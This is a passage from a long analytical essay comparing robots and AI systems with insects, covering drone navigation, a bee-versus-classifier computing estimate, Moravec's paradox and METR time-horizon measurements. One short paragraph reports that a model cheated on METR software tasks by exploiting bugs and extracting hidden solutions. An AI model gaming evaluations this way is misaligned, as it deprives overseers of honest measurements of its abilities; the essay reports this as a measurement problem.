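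This shows that a chip of roughly insect scale can support very fast, precise flight. But Swift had trained for that particular course, and its engineers had not trained it to recover from a crash. Honeybees sometimes crash when they land, as de Croon and colleagues point out, but their small size protects them from damage. A heavier drone is more easily damaged, so it has to avoid more mistakes. Nobody has raced a drone against a bee through unfamiliar bushes, which would be a more useful comparison than a race against people.

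Legged robots have also improved since Brooks's day. In 2022 engineers at ETH Zurich reported that their four-legged robot ANYmal had finished an hour-long Alpine hike in the time recommended for people. It combined visual data about the ground with feedback from its legs, so it could keep walking when snow or tall grass made the visual data unreliable. This is impressive, but it can't settle whether ANYmal walks as well as an ant, because ants can climb walls and are so small that gravel is like boulders to them.

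Robots can recover from some injuries too. In 2015 researchers showed that a six-legged robot with a damaged leg could find a new way to walk in less than two minutes. The robot had a large collection of possible gaits from simulation, and it tried promising ones until one worked. The desert ants with shortened legs did not need to search, because their normal gait still worked. The two injuries are too different for us to tell from them whether the ants or the robot recover better.

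In a few jobs, engineers still use living insects, or parts of them. After an earthquake in Myanmar, rescuers searched the debris with live cockroaches carrying infrared cameras, according to Hsiao and colleagues. A small drone called Smellicopter uses a moth's antenna to find the source of a smell, because insect antennae detect smells far better than artificial sensors do. The cockroaches are good evidence that robots of a similar size are not yet ready for such work. The antenna is evidence only about sensors, since a better program can't respond to a smell the sensor missed.

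### Finding the way home

By copying insects, robots have come closest to matching them in navigation. In *Visual route following for tiny autonomous robots*, van Dijk, De Wagter and de Croon (2024) built a 56-gram drone that retraces its route much as an ant might. On the way out, the drone stores compressed panoramic pictures of its surroundings. On the way back, it uses path integration to get near the place where it took the latest picture, then moves until its present view matches that picture. This removes the accumulated error before the drone sets off for the next place.

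Matching works only within a limited area around the spot where the drone took a picture. Earlier robots took pictures so close together that these areas overlapped, which used a lot of memory. Van Dijk and colleagues spaced the pictures as far apart as they could while still expecting path integration to bring the drone into the next area.

The drone followed routes of up to 100 metres using less than 20 bytes of memory per metre, or under 2 kilobytes in total. The outdoor robot that needed 3 megabytes per kilometre used at least 150 times as much memory per metre. The drone's computer is an STM32F4, the microcontroller whose computing power is just below the lowest estimate for a bee's brain. So the drone does part of what an insect does with less computing power than the insect seems to have.

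The drone does only part of what a navigating ant does, though. TU Delft's *Ant insights lead to robot navigation breakthrough* acknowledges that the drone makes no map and can only return to where it started. It also needs the route to stay clear of new obstacles. Ants that knew two feeders could often choose the right direction from one to the other, which the drone cannot do.

The same laboratory then copied honeybees, which make short looping flights around their hive before they forage. *Efficient robot navigation inspired by honeybee learning flights* (Ou, Hagenaars and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that also begins with a short flight around its home, taking pictures. These pictures train a small neural network to estimate the direction and distance of home from any view nearby. Nobody has to label the pictures, because path integration provides the directions and distances and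 is still fairly accurate so close to home. The drone can then fly far away, return in a nearly straight line by path integration, and switch to the network when it gets close.

The network needs very few real pictures. In larger outdoor areas, the learning flight passes through 36 points. A program then turns each panoramic picture into 360 training examples by rotating it in one-degree steps.

Ou and colleagues used two networks, of 3.4 and 42 kilobytes. On flights of 30 to 110 metres, the drone always got within half a metre of home. On flights of 200 to 600 metres at a large, open site, it succeeded 70% of the time. Sun glare caused some failures, and strong wind caused others by tilting the camera. The site had so few landmarks that the researchers put objects on the ground to help.

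They also compared the drone's path integration with insects'. They used a simulation to work out how large the familiar area around home would have to be for 99% of returning drones to reach it. With the drone's typical errors, this area was 3.84% of the total area the drone flew over. Rough estimates of insects' errors gave 3.4% for honeybees and 7.6% for desert ants. By this measure the drone does about as well as both, although honeybees can find their way back from several kilometres away.

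The result is less impressive than it first appears. The 3.4 kilobytes cover only the network's stored connections, not the pictures it analyses. Each picture has 192 by 1,800 pixels in three colours, or about a million numbers. At one byte each, a single picture would take up five times the memory of van Dijk and colleagues' microcontroller. The drone used a Raspberry Pi 4, which is much more powerful than that microcontroller. Ou and colleagues suggest that a microcontroller might be enough, but it would probably need smaller pictures.

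The perfect score on shorter flights also comes from only 17 complete flights. A drone that failed on one flight in seven would still have about a 7% chance of completing all 17. The experiments show that the method works, but not that it is as reliable as an insect needs it to be.

A wheeled robot from the University of Groningen copies how insects get through narrow spaces. *Darting around with a tiny brain* (Vlek, 2024) explains that as an animal moves forward, nearby things sweep across its view faster than distant things. The robot always steers towards the area with the least apparent motion, which is usually the most open. If it drifts towards one wall of a corridor, that wall seems to move faster, so the robot turns away and ends up in the middle.

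Turning confuses this signal, and insects simplify the problem by alternating straight flight with turns. The physical robot drove along a corridor with a random pattern printed on its walls, while the tests with obstacles and small openings were virtual. Elisabetta Chicca, who supervised the work, says the model will perform in all kinds of environments. However, a pattern makes motion easy to see, and the robot might detect very little motion near a plain white wall.

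### A bee and an image classifier

Few comparisons measure an insect and a machine on similar tasks and also estimate the computing each one used. Eleni Shor (guicost) made one to test a claim in Cotra's report on AI timelines. Cotra had argued that computer vision programs were about as capable as bees at visual tasks and used a similar amount of computing. If so, the computing power of a human brain may be a useful guide to how much transformative AI, meaning AI with an enormous effect on the world, would need.

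Shor chose few-shot image classification, in which a learner sees one or a few examples of each category and then classifies new pictures. The bee's score comes from a 2004 experiment by Zhang and colleagues. As in the tests of sameness, a bee saw a sample picture in a maze and got sugar only if it then chose the match. This time it chose among four pictures on the far wall of the next chamber, each with a tube beside it.

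The pictures showed star-shaped flowers, round flowers, plant stems and landscapes. Over three days of training, each bee made about 80 rewarded visits and learned to find an exact copy of the sample. Then the researchers replaced the four pictures with new ones, so the bees had to find a different picture of the same kind as the sample. They chose correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, though nobody had trained them to match categories.

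The bees did no better at finding exact copies, perhaps because they couldn't see the pictures well. Shor estimates that a bee saw each picture at a resolution of only 20 by 20 pixels.

Shor compared the bee with a neural network that Lee and colleagues published in 2019. Given one example from each of five categories, the network classified new 32-by-32-pixel pictures with 72.8% accuracy. Other programs scored up to about 90%, but Shor wanted the one closest to the bee.

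Shor converted the bee's 60% score with four pictures into an equivalent score of about 55% with five, because choosing among five is harder. The conversion treats a chooser as a set of yes-or-no detectors, one for each category, with a fixed error rate. A simpler calculation gives nearly the same answer. A bee that scores 60% with three wrong pictures is 4.5 times as likely to choose the right picture as any particular wrong one, since 4.5/(4.5 + 3) is 60%. With four wrong pictures, the same ratio gives 4.5/(4.5 + 4), or about 53%.

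To estimate the machine's computing, Shor started from a similar network with 18 layers, which takes about 5 × 10^8 FLOP to process a picture of 112 by 112 pixels. Lee and colleagues' network has 12 layers and smaller pictures:

5 × 10^8 × (12/18) × (32/112)² ≈ 2.7 × 10^7 FLOP

Shor gives the result as 2 × 10^7, apparently because the formula in the post has 122 in place of 112. That error makes little difference. The larger problem is that the formula adjusts for the number of layers but not for their width, and a layer twice as wide takes about four times the computation. The figure could easily be ten times too low, and Shor acknowledges that a calculation from the network's exact design would probably be more accurate.

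The bee's figure starts from the central estimate for its whole brain, 1.3 × 10^10 FLOP/s. About a third of a bee's neurons are in the mushroom bodies, which handle much of its learning, so Shor counts a third of the computing. Zhang and colleagues' records suggest that each visit to the maze took at most 30 seconds, and Shor guesses that the bee spent five of them on the choice:

1.3 × 10^10 FLOP/s × 1/3 × 5 s ≈ 2 × 10^10 FLOP

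The machine therefore seems to do slightly better with a thousandth of the bee's computing. But estimates for a whole bee brain range from 2 × 10^8 to 1.1 × 10^12 FLOP/s. With the other assumptions unchanged, the bee could be using about 17 to 90,000 times as much computing as the machine. If the bee made its choice in one second, all these ratios would be a fifth as large.

The strongest objection is that the bee also uses its brain for other tasks while it looks at the pictures, such as flying, judging distances and remembering the way out. Carlsmith guessed that people use between 0.3% and 10% of their visual cortex for the kind of work an image classifier does. If the same share applied to the bee's mushroom bodies, the thousandfold gap would shrink to between threefold and a hundredfold. Shor thinks the machine would still have an advantage, partly because it is more accurate.

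Rohin Shah, who reviewed the study for the *Alignment Newsletter*, added that a bee may recognise the right picture but want to do something else, so a bee that classifies pictures with 90% accuracy might fly to the right one only 60% of the time. He also expected bees to cope better with unfamiliar kinds of image, such as stylised drawings. Shor thought this was plausible, since bees in another experiment distinguished symmetrical from asymmetrical patterns about 85% of the time.

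Another reader pointed out that the comparison leaves out training, which takes most of a neural network's computing. At the billion-to-one ratio in Carlsmith's example, training would take about 2 × 10^16 FLOP, as much as a bee's whole brain does in 18 days by the central estimate. The bees trained for three days, so on this rough count the machine loses its advantage, although the count leaves out the evolution of the bee's brain.

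Bees also need far fewer examples. The network's designers built it specifically for this kind of problem and trained it on a large collection of labelled pictures before the test. The bees saw four pictures repeatedly, learned to match identical pictures, and then matched pictures by category without further training. Shor finds the bees' learning more impressive than the machine's. But bees may have evolved to notice the differences between flowers, stems and landscapes, in which case they didn't have to learn the categories entirely from the experiment.

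Some replies favoured the machine. One reader said engineers can often cut the computation a network needs by a factor of ten with little loss of accuracy, for example by using less precise numbers. The two tests also used different pictures, so a difference in difficulty may explain part of the gap between 55% and 72.8%. Shor suspects the bees had the harder set, because the two kinds of flower looked so alike.

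Shor concluded that the study mildly supports Cotra's approach. If transformative AI also needed only a thousandth of the human brain's computing, Cotra's median date for it would move from about 2050 to 2035, but Shor recommended moving it only to 2045. Shah agreed that AI would need less computing than the brain, but thought the difference would be much smaller for work that needs a broad understanding of the world. His estimate, which he called a wild guess, was that transformative AI would need a twentieth of the human brain's computing.

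Even a perfect comparison on this task could not show that the machine is insect-level, because machines can do very well on a narrow task by leaving out everything else. Shor gives a similar example with people. By Carlsmith's estimates, a person uses a few quadrillion times as much computing as a desktop computer does to add two numbers, but nobody would conclude that the computer has matched human intelligence.

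The classifier only has to name pictures that have already been cropped, while the bee has to find the maze, fly through it, remember the sample, land on a tube and carry the sugar home. One reader of the study suggested that a better test would be to combine many learning programs into a virtual bee and see how much of a real bee's behaviour it could reproduce.

### Weeks without help

To survive outdoors, an animal or robot must combine these abilities and keep succeeding. Suppose a robot makes ten foraging trips a day for three weeks, and each trip has a 99% chance of success. Its chance of completing all 210 trips is 0.99^210, or about 12%. To have an even chance, it would need to fail only about once in 300 trips. Not all wild insects survive, so a fair standard for robots would be the insects' survival rate.

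A robot that works alone has to move, avoid collisions, find its way, do its job and recharge. In 2022 de Croon and colleagues found that research on insect-inspired robots had mostly dealt with these tasks one at a time, often in simplified surroundings. Ou and colleagues' drone combines several of them, but it can't yet recognise a charging station and land precisely on it. It also has no search routine for when it fails to find home, whereas a lost ant searches by walking in widening loops.

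Robotaxis come closer to working for long periods in an unpredictable world. They are a generous test of the third premise, since a car can carry far more computing power than an insect brain seems to need. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, issued a recall after a flooding incident in April 2026. A car can drive well for a long time without meeting a flooded road, so a good record on dry roads is weak evidence of how it will handle a flooded one.

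Floods kill insects too, so this failure doesn't by itself put the cars below insects. In the United States, a recall can be a software update, which lets engineers correct every car at once. A wasp that escapes from a flooded burrow can't pass what she learned to every other wasp. But the cars depend on people to correct, charge, clean and repair them, and the wasp lives without that help.

Some machines collect their own energy outdoors. NASA's Opportunity rover ran on sunlight on Mars for more than fourteen years, and sailing drones that use wind and solar power can spend months at sea. However, people on Earth told the rover where to go, and people plan the drones' missions. The machines also do not have to forage, because sunlight and wind reach them.

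Finding food is much harder. In the 2000s a laboratory in Bristol built EcoBot II, a small robot that got its electricity by digesting dead flies, but people had to supply the flies. None of these machines finds scattered food, avoids enemies and looks after itself for weeks without supervision, as a solitary wasp does. The third premise is strongest here because success depends on the body, the energy supply and the software together, so software alone can't explain the failure.

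### The abilities compared

Each verdict below applies only to the evidence named in its row. "Not measured" means that no evidence here compares a robot with an insect under similar conditions.

| Ability | Evidence | Machines compared with insects |
|---|---|---|
| Fast turns at insect size | Double somersault at 7,200 degrees a second by Kim and colleagues' robot, with power and control off board | Ahead |
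| Lift per watt at insect size | Jafferis and Helbling's solar-powered robot matches bees | Level |
| Independent flight at insect size | Ten seconds with sensing and computing on board but power from a wire, by Hsiao and colleagues' robot | Behind |
| Walking on rough ground | ANYmal's Alpine hike, at a much larger size | Not measured |
| Accuracy of path integration | Simulated errors of Ou and colleagues' drone, compared with estimates for bees and ants | Level |
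| Returning home over long distances | Drone succeeds in 70% of flights of 200 to 600 metres, while bees return from several kilometres | Behind |
| Finding the source of a smell | Smellicopter relies on a moth's antenna | Behind, mainly because of sensors |
| Classifying small pictures | 72.8% for the network and about 55% for bees in guicost's comparison, with different pictures | Ahead |
| Learning from few examples | Bees match categories after about 80 visits, while the network needs a large training set | Behind |
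| Choosing where to forage | No robot and insect have faced the same choice of patches | Not measured |
| Goal-directed choice in the strict sense | No full test of devaluation and contingency in insects | Not measured |
| Recovery from damage | A robot finds a new gait within two minutes, and ants keep walking on shortened legs | Not measured |
| Weeks of unaided survival, including finding food | Solar rovers and sailing drones last longer than many insects, but with human supervision | Behind |

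## Whether insect-level robots must come before human-level AI

Robots are still worse than insects at finding food, following smells and surviving without help. Whether this matters for human-level AI depends on the insect argument's unstated assumption that abilities form a ladder, with insects on a low rung and people near the top. If they do, a machine that is still below insects can't be close to people.

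The ladder could mean that engineers have to build insect-like machines before human-like ones. It could also mean that people can do everything insects can and more, so a machine that fell short of insects couldn't match people. Or it could mean that most of the work is in reaching insect abilities, and that human reasoning can then be added fairly quickly. Brooks believed this third claim, and it was one of his reasons for building insect-like robots first.

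### Brooks's evolutionary clock

In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), Brooks listed when forms of life appeared. The last column gives each date as a share of the time since the first cells.

| Event | Brooks's date (years ago) | Time already gone |
|---|---|---|
| Single cells | 3.5 billion | 0% |
| Photosynthetic plants | 2.5 billion | 29% |
| First fish and vertebrates | 550 million | 84% |
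| Insects | 450 million | 87% |
| Mammals | 250 million | 93% |
| Primates | 120 million | 97% |
| Immediate predecessors of the great apes | 18 million | 99.5% |
| Humans in roughly their present form | 2.5 million | 99.93% |
| Writing | under 5,000 | over 99.999% |

He added that expert knowledge developed only in the last few hundred years. He concluded that language, problem solving and reason must be fairly simple once a creature can move around in a changing world and sense enough of it to survive and breed. Those basic abilities took nearly all of evolutionary time to develop, so he expected them to be the hard part for engineers too.

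Biologists have since revised some of these dates, but the bigger problem is the choice of starting point. For most of the first 87% of the timeline, there were no animals. Evolution was producing genes, metabolism and photosynthesis, which a robot doesn't need. In a passage of *Mind Children* that Gurevich and Blass reprint in *On logic and generative AI* (2024), Moravec dated the first many-celled animals to about a billion years ago. From there, evolution took 550 million years to reach insects and another 450 million to reach people. Measured this way, the time before insects falls to 55% of the total, which gives little reason to think that everything afterwards was easy.

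Evolutionary time is also a rough measure of difficulty. An ability may appear late because it was hard to evolve, or because it had brought no advantage before. Brooks didn't claim much precision about the biology. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* quotes him calling his account of new abilities building on old ones a "very approximate hand waving model of evolution".

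Even if animals had to evolve an insect's skills before they could reason, engineers might not have to build those skills first. Language models learn from text written by people with bodies, a huge record of human reasoning that evolution did not have.

A good test of this comes from Brooks's *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I* (2018), which discusses a program that had captioned a photograph as young people playing Frisbee. A person who could write that caption could also say roughly how far people can throw a Frisbee, whether they can eat one, and whether a three-month-old can play. The program could answer none of these questions. Brooks guessed that human-level AI would take a hundred years, and perhaps several hundred. He was right that the program had no wider competence, but language models now answer such questions easily, so a program can acquire much of the missing knowledge without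 a body.

Knowledge from text can still have odd gaps. In April 2024 Gurevich and Blass asked Google's Gemini about two animals of one kind and three of another in a closed space. It answered that there would still be five a month later, even though the animals could eat each other, die or give birth. When they tried again in early May, Gemini had improved but still made similar mistakes.

In *Intelligence with Representation*, the AI researcher Luc Steels agrees with Brooks that a robot may not need internal symbols for many sensory and motor skills, but argues that they become crucial for higher levels of thought. He proposed that robots could develop these symbols by playing language games with one another. If he is right, improving an insect-like robot would not be enough to produce reasoning, and Brooks's last step might not be so quick.

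### Moravec's paradox

By the 1980s, machines seemed to be acquiring advanced abilities before basic ones. Moravec wrote in 1988 that programs could match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move. This contrast became known as Moravec's paradox. He recalled that in the early 1970s, some builders of successful reasoning programs seemed to suspect that roboticists were making so little progress because they were less clever.

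His explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been under pressure to see and move well for a very long time, and the human brain has inherited the resulting abilities. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People find it harder than walking because they are still bad at it but superb at walking.

Brooks used nearly the same history to argue that engineers should start with the old abilities because the new ones would follow quickly. Moravec's examples suggest instead that engineers can reach some of the new abilities directly. A machine might then do advanced mathematics long before it can clear a table, and its clumsiness would be little evidence about its mathematical ability. But Moravec believed that human reasoning works only because much older, mostly unconscious knowledge supports it. The disagreement is about whether machine reasoning needs the same support.

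In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), an essay for the website AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that nobody has tested the paradox. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright a picture is, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. AI researchers find these tasks less interesting, so they mostly discuss tasks that are easy for people but hard for machines, or the reverse.

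That selection alone can create the paradox. Suppose there are 100 tasks of each of the four kinds. Across all 400, knowing how hard a task is for people doesn't help predict how hard it is for machines. If researchers ignore the 200 that are easy for both or hard for both, every remaining task is easy for one and hard for the other.

Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. The reasoning programs that Moravec praised worked in small, closed worlds with complete rules. Reasoning about law or science needs common sense, which is supposed to be hard for machines, so there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that is easy for them. This partly supports Brooks, because reasoning in the open world may depend on more basic abilities.

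Computer vision is a problem for the view that old abilities are the hard ones. It was a standard example of Moravec's paradox until around 2012, when neural networks running on graphics processors became much better at recognising objects. Narayanan points out that most of the scientific ideas predated Moravec's book, and he attributes the delay largely to the need for graphics processors. The networks also needed large collections of labelled pictures. But if he is even partly right, researchers had to wait for better hardware before they could reproduce one of the oldest animal abilities, which is nearly the opposite of what the insect argument concludes.

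Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, tried to repair the evolutionary explanation by adding a second condition. To be hard to copy, an ability must be old and must also have mattered so much for survival and reproduction that selection kept improving it. Age isn't enough, because communication is old and computers exchange information far faster than people do. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Early communication didn't meet the second, since an animal gains little from being good at it when its neighbours are bad.

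Erdil thinks people judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers are ahead of everyone else. Mathematics therefore seems harder than walking, because mathematical talent varies enormously and nearly everyone walks well. He predicted that AI would automate software engineering and the abstract parts of mathematics and science before the work of mechanics, plumbers and surgeons. Events since 2024 have mostly matched his prediction, but one could have made the same prediction from the huge supply of text and code for training.

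He also points out that a human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, far less than the 100 terabytes or more needed to store the strengths of a brain's synapses. Genes can't specify most of those strengths, so evolution must have produced a brain that learns the rest during life.

A honeybee's genome has roughly 230 million letters, or about 58 megabytes, compared with about a gigabyte for its synapses. By the same calculation, then, a bee's brain holds about 17 times as much information as its genome, while a person's holds more than 100,000 times as much. Genes could fix a much larger share of the wiring in a bee than in a person, although the calculation doesn't show that they do. If insects inherit most of their competence and people learn most of theirs, a machine that is very good at learning could approach human abilities without first going through an insect-like stage.

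### Whether intelligence has levels

Pat Hayes, a computer scientist known for his work on common-sense reasoning, rejected the idea that intelligence is a ladder. When an interviewer asked when to expect human-level machine intelligence, he replied that the notion wasn't meaningful. He said AI systems had been superhuman in some ways for years and were subhuman, or simply non-human, in others. He thought intelligence had too many sides to be measured on a single scale, like sea level. For example, he expected a self-driving car to drive better than any person, because it would not share human limits on attention and reaction time, but it would still not be an artificial person.

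Brandon Rohrer, a roboticist who answered the same questions, held a view closer to Brooks's. He thought a robot that could learn from experience in a complex, unstructured environment would probably be a milestone, with human-level AI perhaps 20 years away. Hayes said there were no milestones in AI.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar argument about people. Humans seem general because they are good at what their ancestors needed, such as moving, planning and understanding what they see. They do poorly outside that range. For example, it is not computationally difficult to play chess far better than the best human, and no human can echolocate as well as a bat.

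Humans can't do everything insects can. Some insects can wander for a kilometre across a featureless salt pan and then walk straight back to a small hole in the ground, which few people could do. A machine therefore doesn't have to match insects at everything to count as human-level, since humans don't.

Taken literally, Hayes's view also makes "insect-level intelligence" meaningless, both in Bostrom's claim that 1970s computers had reached it and in the insect argument's reply that robots still haven't. A milder version seems more reasonable, in which people can compare animals and machines on one specific ability at a time. Some abilities may depend on others, but showing this takes evidence.

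### Mitchell's four fallacies

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, describes four fallacies behind many predictions that human-level AI is near. Her points don't all support the same side of this debate.

People often treat success at a narrow task as a step towards general intelligence. Mitchell quotes the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The comparison counts against the idea that insect-level robots must come before human-level AI, because a robot that lands like a bee may be no closer to human-level AI. It counts equally against treating a high score in mathematics as a sign that human-level AI is close.

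Mitchell criticizes the belief that things people find easy will also be easy for machines, which is the mistake behind Moravec's paradox. Her criticism supports Brooks because it warns engineers not to dismiss walking and seeing as minor details. But she also listed conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, and within a few years chatbots could converse fluently.

Mitchell borrows the phrase "wishful mnemonics" for names that suggest more than a program can do. Labelling part of a program "GOAL" does not give the program a goal, and a program that outscores people on a reading test may be using a shortcut. This point supports sceptics on both sides, those who doubt that a robot forages and those who doubt that a software agent wants anything.

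The last fallacy is that intelligence is all in the brain. Mitchell criticises forecasters who plan to match the brain's computing power and then find the right software, citing Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s as an example. She argues that human thought also depends on the body, emotions and social life. If she is right, this supports the insect argument's conclusion that hardware isn't enough, but it also undermines the second premise, which compares only chips and brains.

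One prediction that Mitchell criticized looks better now than it did in 2021. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had predicted that understanding documents at a human level would probably take trillions of connections rather than billions, and he trusted hardware engineers to make networks that large possible. Networks have since grown enormously and become much better at handling documents, though they still have no bodies.

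### Mathematics and week-long tasks

Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. The best AI system solved about 5% of the 50 problems in Tier 4, the hardest group, when Epoch AI launched it in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 42 of the 43 problems in a corrected set, a score of 97.6%.

The score has limits because it covers only 43 problems, and Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A system can also give the right answer without a proof that would satisfy a mathematician. The score also doesn't measure the ability to choose a good problem, which is a large part of research.

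METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures something broader. It gives the same tasks, mostly in software, to people and AI systems, and records how long the people take. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human time, at which it succeeds half the time. A system with a 16-hour horizon succeeds at half of the tasks that take people 16 hours, but may itself spend more or less time on them.

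METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to the system's successes and failures. The curve can be written as:

odds of success = (H / t)^k

H is the 50% horizon, t is the time a person needs, and k determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* (2026). Its 80% horizon was 4 hours, according to Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). An 80% chance is odds of 4 to 1, so k is 1 if the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours.

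On that curve, the model succeeds at about 94% of one-hour tasks and 29% of forty-hour tasks. It reaches 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes. Even a 99% success rate would not give the foraging robot imagined earlier a good chance of getting through three weeks. A system can have a very long time horizon and still be too unreliable for work like that.

METR's measurements are also less reliable for long tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's confidence interval for another Anthropic model ran from 5 to 66 hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs and extracted hidden solutions so often that its horizon could be 11 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating. Lee is more concerned that the tasks are self-contained and easy to check, while real work often involves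 other people and changing goals.

In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models did much worse when a task needed judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

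Results from real work are also lower. Naam calculates that AI systems succeed 80% of the time only on research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. These times would be longer if the required success rate were lower. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that its agents complete 46% of tasks of that length unaided, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The agents are improving quickly, but people could not leave them to do most of the work unsupervised.

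They also struggle with ordinary office work. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* (2026) reports that the best model completed only 12% of the work on GDPx, a test of long professional assignments in simulated workplaces. In another test, of everyday email and calendar chores, agents failed to allow for collecting a child from school in 79.5% of cases, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* (2026).

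Even so, these agents' behavior is hard to describe without mentioning goals. A programming agent writes code, runs a test, reads the error message and tries something else. Dickinson and Balleine's tests would be easy to adapt. To test devaluation, an experimenter could tell the agent that nobody needs the report any more and see whether it drops the remaining steps. To test contingency, the experimenter could disable a command and see whether the agent looks for another way.

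Current agents would probably pass both tests fairly often, which no one has shown an insect can do. They might pass by reproducing patterns from text about people with goals, as Mitchell's warning suggests. But the insect argument's third premise is about behaviour, and a software agent can apparently behave in a more goal-directed way than a bee without being able to fly, walk or find food.

### What counts as human-level

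If human-level AI means AI that does most cognitive work about as well as people, insect-level robots probably don't have to come first. Systems without bodies already do mathematics and programming that most people can't. They still lack good judgement and reliability, but there is little evidence that building a robot bee would provide either. So even if the insect argument's third premise is true, it implies little about how close human-level AI is or whether hardware is holding it back.

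Someone who believes in the ladder could reply that an agent that forgets the school run lacks the steadiness that keeps a wasp alive for weeks. Brooks made a related point in 2018, when he wrote that neural networks handle one transaction after another, while his robots have to keep existing in a changing world. This is a reasonable guess about what agents lack. But agents have become more successful at long tasks without any matching progress in robots that forage, so their improvement doesn't seem to depend on it.

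Cognitive AI might even come first and help to build the robots. METR studied Anthropic's internal data and estimated that by October 2026 the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and said it was sure that faster growth in computing was not the cause, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

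That estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. Anthropic also removed most of the strongest evidence from the public report. Naam adds that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that higher spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. If METR is roughly right, though, software without a body is already helping to develop its successors, and engineers could use similar help to design a robot.

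Robots matter much more if human-level AI has to do physical work. A plumber or nurse needs balance, sight and skilled hands, so a machine that can't cope with a cluttered room isn't human-level in this sense. Some of the abilities compared with those of insects, such as stable movement, would have to come before human-level AI or at the same time.

But a robot plumber doesn't need to fly, track a smell or find its own energy outdoors. Most human plumbers couldn't find their own food outdoors for three weeks, because they depend on shops, farms and other people. Robots are furthest behind insects at supporting themselves in the wild, and human-level AI may not need that ability even when the definition includes physical work.

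### Bodies and budgets

A robot can also fail at physical work for reasons that neither a better algorithm nor a faster chip would fix, such as a weak battery. Batteries and sensors limit several of the robots that have been compared with insects. Erdil points out that an animal's old skills also depend on eyes, ears and other parts of the body as well as the brain.

To test whether a robot's body or its software is at fault, a person can control the robot using only what its sensors detect. If the person can do a job that the software can't, the body is good enough and the software is the problem. In the late 2000s, a person used remote control to make Stanford's PR1 robot tidy a living room, which no program of the time could have done. This suggests that software was already the obstacle for some household robots. The test can slightly overstate the software's shortcomings, because a skilled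 person can make up for poor sensors. It also has to include the power supply, since an insect-sized robot would still need to be plugged in with a person controlling it.

Low investment is harder to rule out. The European programme that turned down Robot Companions offered its winners up to about €1 billion over ten years. Anthropic spent several times that on computing and infrastructure in a single quarter of 2026. Nobody has spent anything close to that much on an artificial insect, and few customers want one. Brooks counted more than 20 million home robots based on his approach by 2018, but he admitted that critics had hoped for super-intelligent robots and complained about getting robot vacuum cleaners instead.

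Investors have recently put billions of dollars into humanoid robots, so a lack of money is becoming a weaker explanation for their failures. It is still a good explanation for why there is no robot wasp, since hardly anyone has had the money or a reason to build one. This weakens the insect argument's first premise.

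## Learning that generalises, and the data robots lack

A robot with a capable body, a fast chip and a generous budget can still fail because it hasn't learned enough or can't use what it has learned in a new place. Many roboticists think this is the main obstacle, but they disagree about whether robots need more data, different data or a better way of learning.

### What it means to learn well

Sample efficiency is how few examples or trials a learner needs to reach a given performance. Robots usually need a lot. In one common method, a person steers a robot arm through an activity lasting 10 to 30 seconds, repeats it hundreds of times, and trains a neural network to imitate the recordings. Brooks quotes this description from a colleague, Benjie Holson, in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (2025). Three hundred repetitions of 20 seconds come to 100 minutes of practice at one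 small job. A honeybee learns to navigate its surroundings in about twenty minutes of practice flights, according to Marshall and Barron (2024), in *Are Transformers Truly Foundational for Robotics?*

Transfer is the ability to apply what one has learned to new tasks, places or bodies. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the company Physical Intelligence that folded shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms after learning to fold from recordings of other, lighter robots.

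A robot can also keep learning after it starts work. Ambi Robotics records its package-sorting machines at work in warehouses and uses the recordings to improve them. The same recordings helped it develop a machine that stacks packages, according to its co-founder, Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*. But Ambi's engineers decide how to use the recordings, whereas a bee that finds an empty flower changes its own behaviour.

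In 2011 or 2012, Brandon Rohrer chose as his milestone a robot that learns from experience in an unstructured environment. He expected human-level AI to follow 20 years after it and gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2052, though he called his answers wild guesses. Whether any robot has reached the milestone depends on how much human help is allowed. Waymo's taxis collect experience on busy streets, but engineers use it to improve the driving. Someone who decided in 2026 that this counts would add Rohrer's 20 years and expect human-level AI in about 2046.

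### How a robot turns pictures into movements
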